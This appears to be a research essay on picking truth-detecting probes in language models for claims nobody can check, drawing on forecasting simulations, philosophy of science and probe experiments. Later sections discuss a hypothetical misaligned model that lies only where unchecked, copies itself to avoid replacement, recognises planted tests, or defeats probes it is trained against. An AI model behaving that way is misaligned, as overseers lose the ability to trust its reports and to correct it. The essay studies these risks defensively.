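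In two pilots, Lee and colleagues made a civilisation a republic or gave it 500 gold. All nine models they compared gained on average from knowing about the change, by 0.029 to 0.057 in the first pilot and 0.013 to 0.062 in the second. One model's score barely moved when the questions used conditional wording but nothing had really been changed, so the wording alone probably didn't cause the gains. The gains are small, and Lee and colleagues describe the pilots as demonstrations. On the ordinary yes-no questions, the nine models' average Brier scores ranged from 0.220 to 0.313, so even in a world with fixed rules, some did worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 0.5 every time.

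To use such worlds for selection, researchers would record each candidate feature's answers to thousands of what-if questions, run the changed games and keep the candidate that did best. The questions could all resolve in a day. But the changed game must use the same random numbers as the original. Otherwise, the Komi may do better because they won a battle by chance, not because of the gold. Lee and colleagues suggest running each starting position many times and scoring forecasts against how often the outcome occurs. This averages out chance, but it again measures what tends to happen. The driving study avoids the problem by running the same simulated world under both actions, which gives an exact answer for that one episode.

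### From games to history

Lee and colleagues provide modest evidence that a feature that gets these questions right is also likely to be right about Britain in 2022. They report a correlation of 0.43 between models' rankings in Freeciv and on a benchmark of real forecasts, but general ability probably explains part of it, as with Paleka and colleagues' consistency scores. Lee and colleagues also warn that Freeciv's computer opponents follow fixed rules, so skill in the game may not transfer to worlds with opponents who adapt, as trade unions and energy companies do. Graziul, Belikov and colleagues (2022), in *Does big data serve policy?*, describe a project that modelled society more closely, in which the US defence research agency DARPA commissioned four simulated social worlds with hidden causes and had teams of social scientists investigate them.

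Even with more realistic rules, the game would also differ from real questions in that nobody has written about the future of the Komi, so there is no prevailing opinion for a candidate to follow. A probe that adds a truth axis to a popularity axis would score these claims by truth alone and look exactly like a pure truth probe. It would go wrong only on real questions, where economists have published opinions. Researchers could make the test harder by adding confident commentators to the game reports and making them wrong half the time.

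History offers some partial checks. *Predicting The Past* (2026) recommends retrodiction, in which historians predict what missing evidence would show if it became public. Someone who thinks an earlier rise would have held down wage demands could predict what the private records of pay negotiations in 2021 will show about employers' expectations, and the prediction would resolve when an archive opens. These questions are close to the inflation question in subject and reasoning, and unlike forecasts, they require inferring earlier hidden circumstances from later events. But they are about the actual past, so two candidates could give the same answers about every document and still differ on what would have happened after an earlier rise.

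Scoblic and colleagues took a different approach to counterfactuals about relations between the United States and China. They had no gold standard, so they used what they call a silver one, which is how much a change in the past would alter analysts' views of the present and future. For example, they estimated that if Taiwan had spent more on defence, the analysts most worried about China would lower their probability of Chinese military aggression within ten years from 39% to 32%. They acknowledge that this measures what policymakers believe, not what would have happened. Using it to choose a truth feature would favour the candidate that best tracks expert opinion.

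### The Galilean strategy

Scientists faced the problem of checking theoretical claims long before language models existed. When Galileo saw points of light near Jupiter through his telescope in 1610, his critics could reasonably ask whether the lights were moons or flaws in the instrument, and nobody could travel to Jupiter to check.

In *Real Realism* (2001), the philosopher Philip Kitcher turned Galileo's answer into a general argument, which he calls the Galilean strategy. Magnus (2003), in *Success, Truth, and the Galilean Strategy*, sets out its premises roughly as follows:

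1. The method gives correct answers wherever people can check it, including cases along the blurred edge of what they can check.
2. The reasons people have for thinking that this edge affects the method's reliability are mistaken.

So the method also gives correct answers where nobody can check it.

Galileo supported the first premise by pointing the telescope at distant buildings. Anyone could see details through it and then walk over to confirm them. He also used it on details that only sharp-eyed people could see unaided, including some in the sky. To support the second, he listed changes he had observed in the heavens, countering the belief that they are perfect and unchanging, and so unlike anything on Earth.

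Bas van Fraassen, the best-known opponent of this kind of argument, would limit its conclusions to what people can observe. When a tree is reflected in a lake, we can look at both the tree and the reflection and learn how they are related. With a microscope image of a single-celled organism, we have only the image and assume that a similar relation holds. Van Fraassen argues that the evidence doesn't compel this assumption, so a reasonable person may remain agnostic, though he doesn't consider it irrational to make the assumption.

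Magnus thinks this objection shows that the argument needs a third premise, a positive reason to expect success in the checkable cases to extend to the others. For a microscope, the reason is that the same physical object is used in the same way whether it is pointed at the date on a coin or at something invisible to the naked eye. Scientists can also extend the range in stages, checking an optical microscope against the eye and an electron microscope against the optical one.

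Kitcher also extended the strategy from instruments to theories. He argued that when people can check, successful theories usually turn out to be true, so we can also infer truth from success for theories about things nobody can observe. He limited this to demanding kinds of success, since a false belief that aliens punish smokers could help someone quit. The success must involve prediction or intervention over a wide range of cases, in tasks where small errors matter, and must not depend on errors that cancel out. Magnus accepts the strategy for microscopes but not for theories. Successful theories are not made of anything, so they lack a microscope's physical continuity, and he sees no other reason to treat them as a single kind of thing.

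### Which premises does a probe meet?

A chosen truth feature can meet the first premise if researchers test it on questions near the limit of what people can settle, as well as on easy ones. A scientific claim that specialists settled after a long dispute is the equivalent of a detail that only sharp-eyed people can see. One test would be to train a model only on text from before 1905, when some physicists still doubted that atoms exist, and check how its candidate features score the claim that they do. Kitcher's conditions on success are also useful. For example, the feature's record should include questions where scoring dramatic claims low doesn't help.

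The second premise is the weakest. Galileo's critics had a reason to think the sky was different, and he gave evidence against it. We also have a reason to think questions nobody can settle are different for a language model, because a composite feature may track truth on questions that can be settled and opinion on those that can't. Nobody has produced evidence that rules this out for any actual probe.

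The third premise is partly true. A linear probe has the same weights for every question, but it applies them to activations computed by the rest of the model, which may compute them differently for different questions. The same probe may therefore measure different things on different questions.

Even if all the premises held, they might support less than Kitcher concludes. Suárez (2009), in *Scientific Realism, the Galilean Strategy, and Representation*, accepts that the strategy commits us to the existence of unobservable things but defends a more modest realism than Kitcher's. A similar position on probes would be that the feature responds to something real in how the model processes a theoretical claim, while leaving open whether that something is truth.

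### Thermometers beyond their range

Instruments sometimes behave differently at the edge of their tested range. In 1759, Joseph Adam Braun, a scientist in St Petersburg, cooled a mercury thermometer until it read hundreds of degrees below zero. The mercury had frozen, at about −39°C, and shrunk sharply. Years of accurate readings in ordinary weather had not revealed this. An alcohol thermometer does not show this sudden drop, because alcohol stays liquid at that temperature.

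The philosopher Hasok Chang discusses this episode in *Inventing Temperature* (2004), along with the opposite problem of measuring the heat of furnaces. In the 1780s, the potter Josiah Wedgwood measured high temperatures by how much pieces of clay shrank. His conversion to Fahrenheit put the melting point of cast iron at nearly 18,000°F, but it is actually around 2,200°F. Other investigators tried the expansion of platinum, the amount of ice that a hot object melts and the time it takes to cool. None of these methods had a proven record at such temperatures either, but they gave roughly similar figures, all far below Wedgwood's, and scientists abandoned the clay scale. In Chang's account, the methods supported each other by agreeing, without any single trusted instrument to justify the rest.

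Agreement between methods is stronger evidence when their errors are independent. Suppose three methods are each right 70% of the time on questions whose answers are equally likely to be yes or no. If their errors are independent and all three answer yes, the odds in favour of yes are 0.7³ to 0.3³, or about 13 to 1. If they always make the same errors, the odds are 7 to 3, the same as for one method alone.

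Three probes on one model are probably closer to the second case, because they read the same activations. Using different models helps less than it seems to, since developers train most of them on much of the same human writing. Mercury, platinum and ice follow different physical laws, and the behavior of a clay piece does not depend on theirs. For truth features, the nearest equivalent would be to combine a probe with methods that don't rely on activation scores, such as a traced account of how the model reached its answer and a calculation that people can check step by step.

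### Truths that a model has to work out

Experiments on arithmetic and counting give some idea of how much the "hidden lenses" change. Poulis and colleagues found that truth directions vary with the layer and the prompt. They designed their tests to separate facts that a model can recall from answers that it has to work out, and trained a linear probe at every layer of four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. The recall tasks used statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", their negations, and pairs of statements joined by "and". The counting tasks asked how many cities on a list are in a given country. The arithmetic tasks used equations with one, two or three operations, and the false equations were off by 10 or less.

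In the main model, Llama-3.1-8B with 32 layers, probes on simple facts were almost perfect from layer 4, but between layers 4 and 10 they scored close to 0 on negated statements and improved only in the middle layers. Probes for arithmetic and for counting over longer lists became accurate much later. At layer 12, a probe for equations with one operation still scored about 0.65. At the same layer, the general truth direction and the one that reverses with "not" accounted for equal shares of the truth-related variation, but by layer 16 the general direction accounted for more. Poulis and colleagues therefore think that the two-axis picture of truth describes a stage in the model's processing and not a permanent feature.

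They then tested whether a probe trained on one task worked on another. These results are from layer 25:

| Probe trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Equations with one operation | Recall tasks | 0.96 |
| Equations with two operations | Equations with three operations | below 0.65 |
| Counting on a list of two cities | Counting on a list of five cities | 0.57 |
| Counting on a list of five cities | Counting on a list of five cities | 0.82 |

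The last two rows are the most informative. Both counting tasks use the same cities and countries and nearly the same wording. A model can handle a list of two by checking each city separately, and performance dropped as soon as the list had three. A probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82, so the model contained usable information about the right answer, but the probe trained on the shorter lists missed most of it. A candidate chosen on short lists would have had a nearly perfect record on them and done little better than guessing on long ones.

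The arithmetic result is harder to interpret because, with three operations, true and false equations were so mixed together in the activations that the model may not have computed the answer, in which case no choice of direction would help. Poulis and colleagues didn't compare the probes with the model's own answers, which would have helped to settle this. They also note that harder statements were longer, that truth may be present in a form a linear probe can't detect, and that they didn't test larger models or models trained to reason in writing. More capable models might need no extra steps for a list of five cities, but they would presumably meet the same difficulty with longer problems.

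Transfer worked better from harder tasks to easier ones than the other way round, at least in the Llama models. This suggests choosing features on questions that take at least as many steps as the target questions, even if fewer such questions are available.

*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) offers minor support from models with fewer than 4 billion parameters. In one of them, a single axis came within 0.051 of a full probe's AUROC on facts the model knew, but fell 0.203 short on a mixture of two datasets. All of these were recall questions. Vicidomini has publicly predicted that arithmetic will partly share the arrangement he found among kinds of recalled fact, but he has not yet tested this.

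### Recall or computation?

Physicists have proposed that dark matter consists of axions, which are hypothetical particles much lighter than electrons. Judging this claim requires combining measurements of how galaxies rotate, searches that found nothing, and calculations of how many axions the early universe would have produced. This takes more steps than any of the tasks above. Given the evidence above, a direction chosen on short questions is unlikely to reflect the result reliably.

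But a language model can also answer the question by recall. Its training data includes the views of hundreds of physicists on axions, and it can easily retrieve the prevailing one. A probe chosen on recalled facts would probably detect that view clearly and give a confident score. The score would be some evidence about dark matter, since physicists' opinions are, but it would add nothing to a survey of physicists. Theoretical questions are therefore closer to computation than to recall when the aim is to learn something that experts don't already believe. A high score alone doesn't show whether the model computed its answer or recalled it.

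Forecasts do test a feature on answers the model had to work out, but most of those answers are only a few short steps from recent news, so they are more like counting two cities than counting five.

Researchers might avoid long computations by having the model write out its argument and applying the probe to each step. The axion argument would become a series of claims about rotation speeds and detector results, many of which people can check. Errors would still accumulate, since a probe that is independently right about each step with probability 0.95 is right about all the steps of a ten-step argument only about 60% of the time. Some steps would also be as hard to settle as the original claim. One example is the judgement that a new kind of particle is a simpler explanation than a change to the law of gravity.

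## Value questions and questions about a model's own safety

Companies that train language models care what a model says about abortion, or about whether it would ever disobey its operators, and they train it accordingly. They have no obvious reason to prefer one answer about axions to another. The training text on abortion and AI disobedience is also full of opinions, many of which are easy to assign to a political side. Answers to questions about the model itself could affect whether a company deploys it, retrains it or shuts it down, so a model with aims of its own would have a reason to mislead.

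None of this applies to questions about next March's interest rate, so a candidate feature can do well on them and we still won't know whether it follows popular opinion, trained answers or a misleading strategy on subjects where those differ from the truth.

### Three claims that never resolve

Here are three claims that no event is likely to settle:

1. The Bank of England should have accepted more unemployment in 2022 to bring inflation down faster.
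2. The payment program that a model has just written contains no flaw that would let an outsider read customers' card numbers.
3. The model would not copy itself to another computer if it learned that its developer was about to replace it and nobody was watching.

Suppose that the program does have such a flaw, that the model would copy itself, and that its activations contain information about both. Four truth-like features might then give these answers:

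| The feature follows | Unemployment | No flaw | Would not copy itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's best information | No definite answer | False | False |
| What people would say | The more common opinion | True, since reviewers found nothing | False, since machines in stories often do |
| What training rewarded | Something for each side | True | True |
| What a misaligned system would say | Whatever the user wants to hear | True | True |

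Three of the four features are wrong about the flaw, so a vote among the candidates would give the wrong answer.

Outcomes can help with parts of the unemployment claim, such as how many jobs a rate rise usually eliminates, but not with how many jobs a point of inflation is worth. Philosophers also disagree about whether the claim can be true or false. Ying and colleagues found good transfer for ethical statements, but that doesn't help much here because people broadly agree about those statements.

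The claim that the program is safe is either true or false, but it can resolve only as false, because the program may have a flaw that nobody has found. A feature that scored every program as flawed would therefore be right in every resolved case. Researchers can get around this by planting a flaw in one of two copies of a program and checking which copy each candidate feature scores as safer, but they can plant only the kinds of flaw they know how to write.

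For the claim about copying, researchers can stage a similar situation and watch what the model does. A question about a staged situation resolves in minutes, and researchers can stage thousands. But a candidate that is right about staged situations may be wrong about a real one, particularly if the model can distinguish the two.

### Maths solutions mixed with political claims

Canavan and colleagues built a dataset in which only some questions have answers by mixing maths solutions with political statements. They used it to compare label-free methods with easy-to-hard generalization, which means training on questions people can grade and hoping the result holds on questions they can't. For the political half, they had GPT-4o mini edit liberal and conservative statements so that nothing in them was objectively right or wrong. One edited statement was that the law should treat the right to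 bear arms as a basic part of personal liberty.

A good method should be confident about the maths and unsure about the politics. To measure this, Canavan and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in all the scores came from the maths:

relative confidence = ½Var(G) / (½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μ_G − μ_P)²)

G is the set of scores on the maths and P the set of scores on the politics. Var is the variance of a set of scores, and μ is its average. Three simple cases show how the measure behaves:

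| Maths scores | Political scores | Relative confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Half at 1, half at −1 | All at 0 | 100% |
| Half at 1, half at −1 | Half at 1, half at −1 | 50% |
| Half at 1, half at −1 | All at 2 | 33% |

With Llama 3.1 70B, every method that used no labels or only easy labels came out below 60%, even those that did well on the maths. If the political and maths scores have the same average, a result below 60% means the political scores had more than four fifths of the spread of the maths scores.

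But the last row of the table shows that a method can do badly without favouring a side on any political claim. CCS failed in roughly this way, by separating the maths from the politics. A clearer example of overconfidence is a prompting method in which the model labels some examples and is then given those labels as a guide for the next round. It did well on the maths but also gave confident scores to the political claims.

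A probe trained with labels for every claim, including a target score of 0.5 for each political claim, did much better. So the activations contained enough information to separate claims with answers from claims without them, at least when one group is about maths and the other about politics, but the other methods' training did not require them to use it.

### Political leaning and accuracy

Canavan and colleagues used PolitiFact statements from a set called LIAR, which labels each statement for accuracy and political leaning. The two labels are uncorrelated. Every method followed political leaning when given a prompt about whether a statement was left-wing, but with a prompt about accuracy, only one family of ensembles followed accuracy at least as closely as political leaning.

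These tests used the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which has had no training to give approved answers, so the political feature must come from its training text. Canavan and colleagues think the methods find whatever is most prominent in the activations. Similarly, when the prompt asked whether online comments were sexually explicit, nearly every method tracked toxicity about as closely as explicitness, or more closely. The LIAR result may also have arisen because a model of this size lacks the information needed to judge the accuracy of many of the statements, while their political side is usually obvious from the wording.

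One of the methods that followed political leaning was a probe trained only on labelled comparisons of numbers, such as whether 51 is larger than 48. These comparisons have no political side, so they don't determine how much weight the probe gives to a political axis. Suppose a model has a truth axis and a political axis, and every comparison scores 0 on the political axis. A probe with weights of 1 on truth and 0 on politics then gives the same training scores as a probe with weights of 1 and 3. But for an inaccurate statement that scores −1 on truth and 1 on politics, the first probe gives −1 and the second gives 2.

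Most questions about interest rates and sports results have the same weakness. Statements like those in LIAR are much better for selecting a truth feature, because a feature that tracks only political leaning would do no better than chance on them. But they can't rule out a feature that tracks accuracy on claims a fact-checker could settle and political leaning on all others.

The number-comparison probe did surprisingly well on a task closer to the claim about the payment program. Canavan and colleagues used sequences of ten computer commands written by GPT-4o mini, some of which downloaded and ran a dummy malicious program. They tested how well each method could distinguish harmful sequences from harmless ones when most or all of the available examples were harmless, as is usual when looking for rare sabotage. No method trained on those examples had an AUROC above 0.75. The number-comparison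 probe, which didn't use them, reached 0.87 on Llama 3.1 70B. It reached only 0.67 on the 8B model, where CCS reached 0.75 when half its examples were harmful.

This is evidence for easy-to-hard generalization, with two reservations. A weaker model had written at least one of the commands in 58% of the harmless sequences and in none of the harmful ones, so a probe could score well partly by detecting which model wrote the commands. The attack was also visible in the commands, and a flaw that nobody will find is presumably harder to see.

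### Partial gains from combining probes

The exceptions on LIAR were ensembles built with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which activations vary most. Canavan and colleagues used each direction as a probe. They weighted the probes using easy labels, as described earlier, and also tried a version without labels that adds probes one at a time and reverses any whose answers differ from the others' on more than half of the examples. They also trained single probes to get the easy questions right while keeping the CCS penalties low on the hard ones.

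PCA ensembles may have done better on LIAR because a prominent political direction has less influence among more than a hundred others. But adding directions has drawbacks. On the mixed set of maths and politics, the PCA ensemble that used easy labels was worse than some other methods at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. Canavan and colleagues warn that failures would go unnoticed in practice, since people would use such methods where they have no answers to check against.

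### Reward models that learned facts and leaned left

Two years earlier, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) found in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* that training on factual truth can affect how a model scores political statements. They studied reward models, which score text to help developers decide which answers to reinforce. Developers usually train reward models on people's preferences, but Fulay and colleagues trained theirs to prefer true statements to false ones. They used three base models, with 160 million, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, and four datasets, for 12 combinations in all. The datasets covered popular misconceptions, school science, claims about entities in Wikipedia, and obvious everyday facts that other language models had written.

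They then scored 13,855 pairs of political statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning, which GPT-3.5 Turbo had written to match in topic, style and length. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the left-leaning statements scored higher on average, and the gap usually grew with model size.

Fulay and colleagues looked for political content in the facts themselves, found it in about 2% of the misconceptions and less than 1% of each other set, and removed it before training. They also checked whether true statements and left-leaning ones share a style, using a basic program that looks only at sequences of three words. This program reproduced the pattern for only one of the four sets, the everyday facts, so style may explain that result.

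Training a reward model changes all its weights, whereas choosing a truth feature means picking from fixed candidates. The experiment is still one of the closest tests of the problem, because the labels came from questions with answers and the researchers applied the resulting scores to statements that often have none. If the scores had tracked only truth, two purely normative statements should have received about the same score.

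Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, argues that we should expect an honest model to lean left. On his view, scientific consensus on subjects such as climate change agrees more often with liberal positions, so the lean that Fulay and colleagues found results from accuracy. This could be part of the explanation, since political statements often assume facts, but it fits some topics better than others. In a regression by Fulay and colleagues, the reward models trained on facts preferred the left-leaning statement by about 0.23 points on labour unions, where scientific consensus settles less than it does on climate. They preferred the right-leaning statement by about 0.15 on the death penalty and 0.03 on taxation. Hagendorff also argues that training a model to avoid harm favours progressive values, but these reward models were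 trained only on facts.

Nobody seems to have published a direct replication, but researchers disagree about how to measure political lean. Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, gave 84 unfinished sentences to the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The base model completed many of them in a partisan voice, sometimes left-wing and sometimes right-wing, while the chat model gave balanced summaries. Tam suggests that earlier studies found a left-wing lean partly because they forced models to agree or disagree with a statement. That objection doesn't apply very well to the reward models, which could give both statements in a pair the same score.

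A balanced answer doesn't show that a model is undecided, either. Tam found that the direction separating Republican from Democratic text was still present in the chat model, though it no longer influenced the output much. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) reports that rewarding a model only for using the same tone towards both sides pushes it towards hedging and refusal. A candidate feature that gives middling scores to political claims may therefore be tracking a trained style. But a direction that detects Republican text isn't evidence that the model agrees with Republicans.

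### A feature for what a misaligned system would say

The hardest candidate to rule out is M, a feature for what a misaligned AI system would say. A misaligned system that wants people's trust answers correctly wherever somebody might check, and gives false answers only where they help it and nobody will find out. M therefore matches T, the feature that follows the model's best information, on every resolved question. Outcomes can't distinguish M from T, just as they can't distinguish the composite feature C from T.

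M's errors do more harm than C's, which come from following educated opinion. Suppose a model writes 1,000 programs, of which 20 have a serious flaw that nobody will find. C misses 10 of the flaws and wrongly reports flaws in 90 safe programs, so it is right 90% of the time. M labels every program safe, so it is right 98% of the time but misses every flaw. Researchers who select for accuracy would therefore choose M, even if they could measure accuracy on the target questions.

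A model can contain M without being misaligned. Its training text includes fiction and argument about deceptive machines, and a feature that represents what such a machine would say could help predict that text. In a misaligned model, M might instead determine the answers people see.

In the closest experiment, almost half of the CCS probes matched Alice's wrong answers about companies. The researchers could see this only because they had the right answers. Farquhar and colleagues caution that they don't know whether their probes were following a character's beliefs. In their simpler experiment, where Alice gave her opinion of a film review, a probe could get the same results by detecting whether two words in the prompt matched. So the experiments show that probes can go wrong in this pattern, but not that a model has a feature for a deceptive speaker.

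Planted flaws offer some protection, because M depends on the model's ability to tell what people will check. Suppose M gives false answers only when the chance of exposure is below 1%, and researchers planted 5% of the flaws. If the model can't tell planted flaws from others, each flaw has at least a 5% chance of being checked, so M reports them all and is as useful as T for this purpose. If M gives false answers anyway, researchers can catch it on the planted flaws. The method fails if the model can recognise planted flaws, for example because they are simpler than real ones.

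### Burns's test for a liar

Burns made the problem easier by assuming that the model doesn't actively try to obscure its representations. The model may write something false, but a probe can still find T in its activations. T and M are then both on the list of candidates, and researchers need one more bit to tell which is which. He sketched a way to get that bit without labels:

1. Take the two candidates without knowing which is T and which is M.
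2. Find the claims on which they disagree. Those are M's lies, whichever candidate M is.
3. Using the representations behind each candidate, train a probe to predict where the disagreements occur.
4. Reject the candidate whose representations predict them better.

The reasoning is that lying takes deliberation. To lie about a flaw, a system has to notice the flaw and then decide to deny it, so its representations should contain some sign that it is lying. An honest system can report the flaw without working out what a liar would say. If a probe predicts the disagreements with an AUROC of 0.95 from one candidate's representations and 0.70 from the other's, the first candidate is probably M. Burns thought researchers could force a simulated misaligned system to deliberate in this way. He offered the idea as a rough sketch, without an experiment.

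The test could fail because of what the claims are about. If M lies only about the model's own safety, both sets of representations will show which claims concern safety, and both will predict the disagreements. To avoid this, researchers could compare only claims about safety, provided M lies about some and not others. But an honest system may also keep track of deception, as a good fraud investigator knows where a fraudster would lie, and it might predict the lies just as well.

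It is also unclear what "the representations behind each candidate" would be. T and M may be two directions in the same activations, so there would be only one set of representations to examine. Researchers could prompt the model to play an honest system in one run and a misaligned one in another, but the prompts would partly determine what the model represents in each run.

The more basic objections concern Burns's assumption that M would be a simulation that doesn't know about the test, because the model would have learned the simulation for other purposes. A misaligned model might know about the test. One commenter worried that a deceptive model could produce only the activations that go with human beliefs when people use it. T would then be missing from the list, and the test would still pick one of the remaining candidates as the honest one. Another commenter pointed out that a method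 relying on incidental properties of a model might stop working if the model were trained against it. If a developer rewards a model for satisfying the probe, the model may learn to satisfy it without becoming honest. Burns agreed that his proposal would fail under such training, but thought it would still be valuable if nobody trained against it.

Another suggestion in the same discussion was to look for inconsistency, since telling the truth consistently takes less effort than keeping an invented story consistent. A lie about the payment program has to fit M's answers about each part of the code, the data that passes through it and what would happen if someone sent it an unusual request. Researchers could ask about each of these and look for contradictions. This would work best against lies with many checkable consequences, and a lie about what the model would do in a situation that never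 arises may have hardly any.

### When should a feature give no answer?

A score near "true" or "false" on the unemployment claim would be misleading from any candidate feature unless people had first agreed how to weigh jobs against inflation. The chosen feature therefore needs some way to abstain.

The simplest rule is to abstain when the score is near the middle. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, point out that a score of 0.5 may mean that the model is uncertain or that the probe can't detect information the model has. The neutral score can also differ between kinds of text. Tam's partisan probe gave Republican tweets an average score of 0.08 and Democratic ones −0.09, so 0 looks neutral. On the 84 unfinished sentences, the chat model's average score was 0.17, further to the Republican side than the average Republican tweet, although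 its answers were balanced. A threshold set on interest-rate questions could be just as wrong for questions about values.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad instead treat "neither" as a third answer. A claim counts as true if the model's knowledge gives it enough support, false if its negation has enough support, and neither if both fall short. With both thresholds at 0.8, a claim with support of 0.9 is true, while a claim with support of 0.6, whose negation has 0.4, is neither. They train a separate probe for each of the three answers and combine the results into probabilities. Conformal prediction then turns these into a set of plausible answers, which may contain one answer, several or none. An empty set means the claim is too unusual to classify.

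Across 16 models, they found a signal for "neither" that was distinct from the signals for true and false. But their examples of "neither" were about invented things that nobody has opinions about, such as a city called Staakess in a country called Marbate. The probe may therefore be detecting unfamiliar names, and it might not react to a familiar argument about unemployment. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) gives another reason to separate unfamiliar statements from familiar ones. It compares well-known fictional statements with newly invented ones, and finds that familiarity is related to how stable a model's beliefs are when some of these statements are treated as true.

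Labels for abstention are easier to get than labels for truth. People can tell that a question depends on values even when they can't answer it, such as whether the Bank should have accepted more unemployment. So researchers can train or test abstention on the target questions themselves, as Canavan and colleagues did with a probe they trained to score political claims at 0.5. But the probe may learn to abstain on politics in general. Researchers could check for this by mixing claims about values with factual claims on the same subject. The feature should classify "British unemployment stayed below 5% in 2022" as true or false, and abstain on whether unemployment should have been higher.

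The other two claims do have answers, so whether to abstain depends on how likely the feature is to be right and how harmful an error would be. If a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one −c and abstaining 0, answering is better than abstaining only when the feature's chance of being right is above c/(1 + c). In the earlier calculation, a candidate that had passed on five kinds of question had a 47% chance of being general. If it is right 90% of the time when it is general and 50% of the time when it isn't, its chance of being right on a target question is 0.47 × 0.9 + 0.53 × 0.5, or about 69%. That is just above the threshold of 67% that applies when an error does twice as much harm as a right answer does good. If an error does ten times as much harm, as it easily could for the payment program, the threshold is 91%, well above the feature's 69%.

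This calculation uses the same chance for every target question, but disagreement between candidates shows which questions deserve more caution. If several candidates have done equally well on the resolved questions, the chosen one can abstain whenever another gives a different answer. A commenter on Burns's proposal suggested a stricter version for safety: treat an action as bad if any consistent and prominent feature in the model classifies it as bad. Researchers then don't have to know which candidate is T, but they do have to treat an abstention as a failure to clear the program, because otherwise M could abstain on every flaw.

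The drawback of this rule is false alarms. If ten candidates each wrongly flag 5% of safe programs, independently of one another, about 40% of safe programs will get at least one false flag. And the rule catches the flaw in the payment program only if the list includes T or another candidate that detects the flaw.
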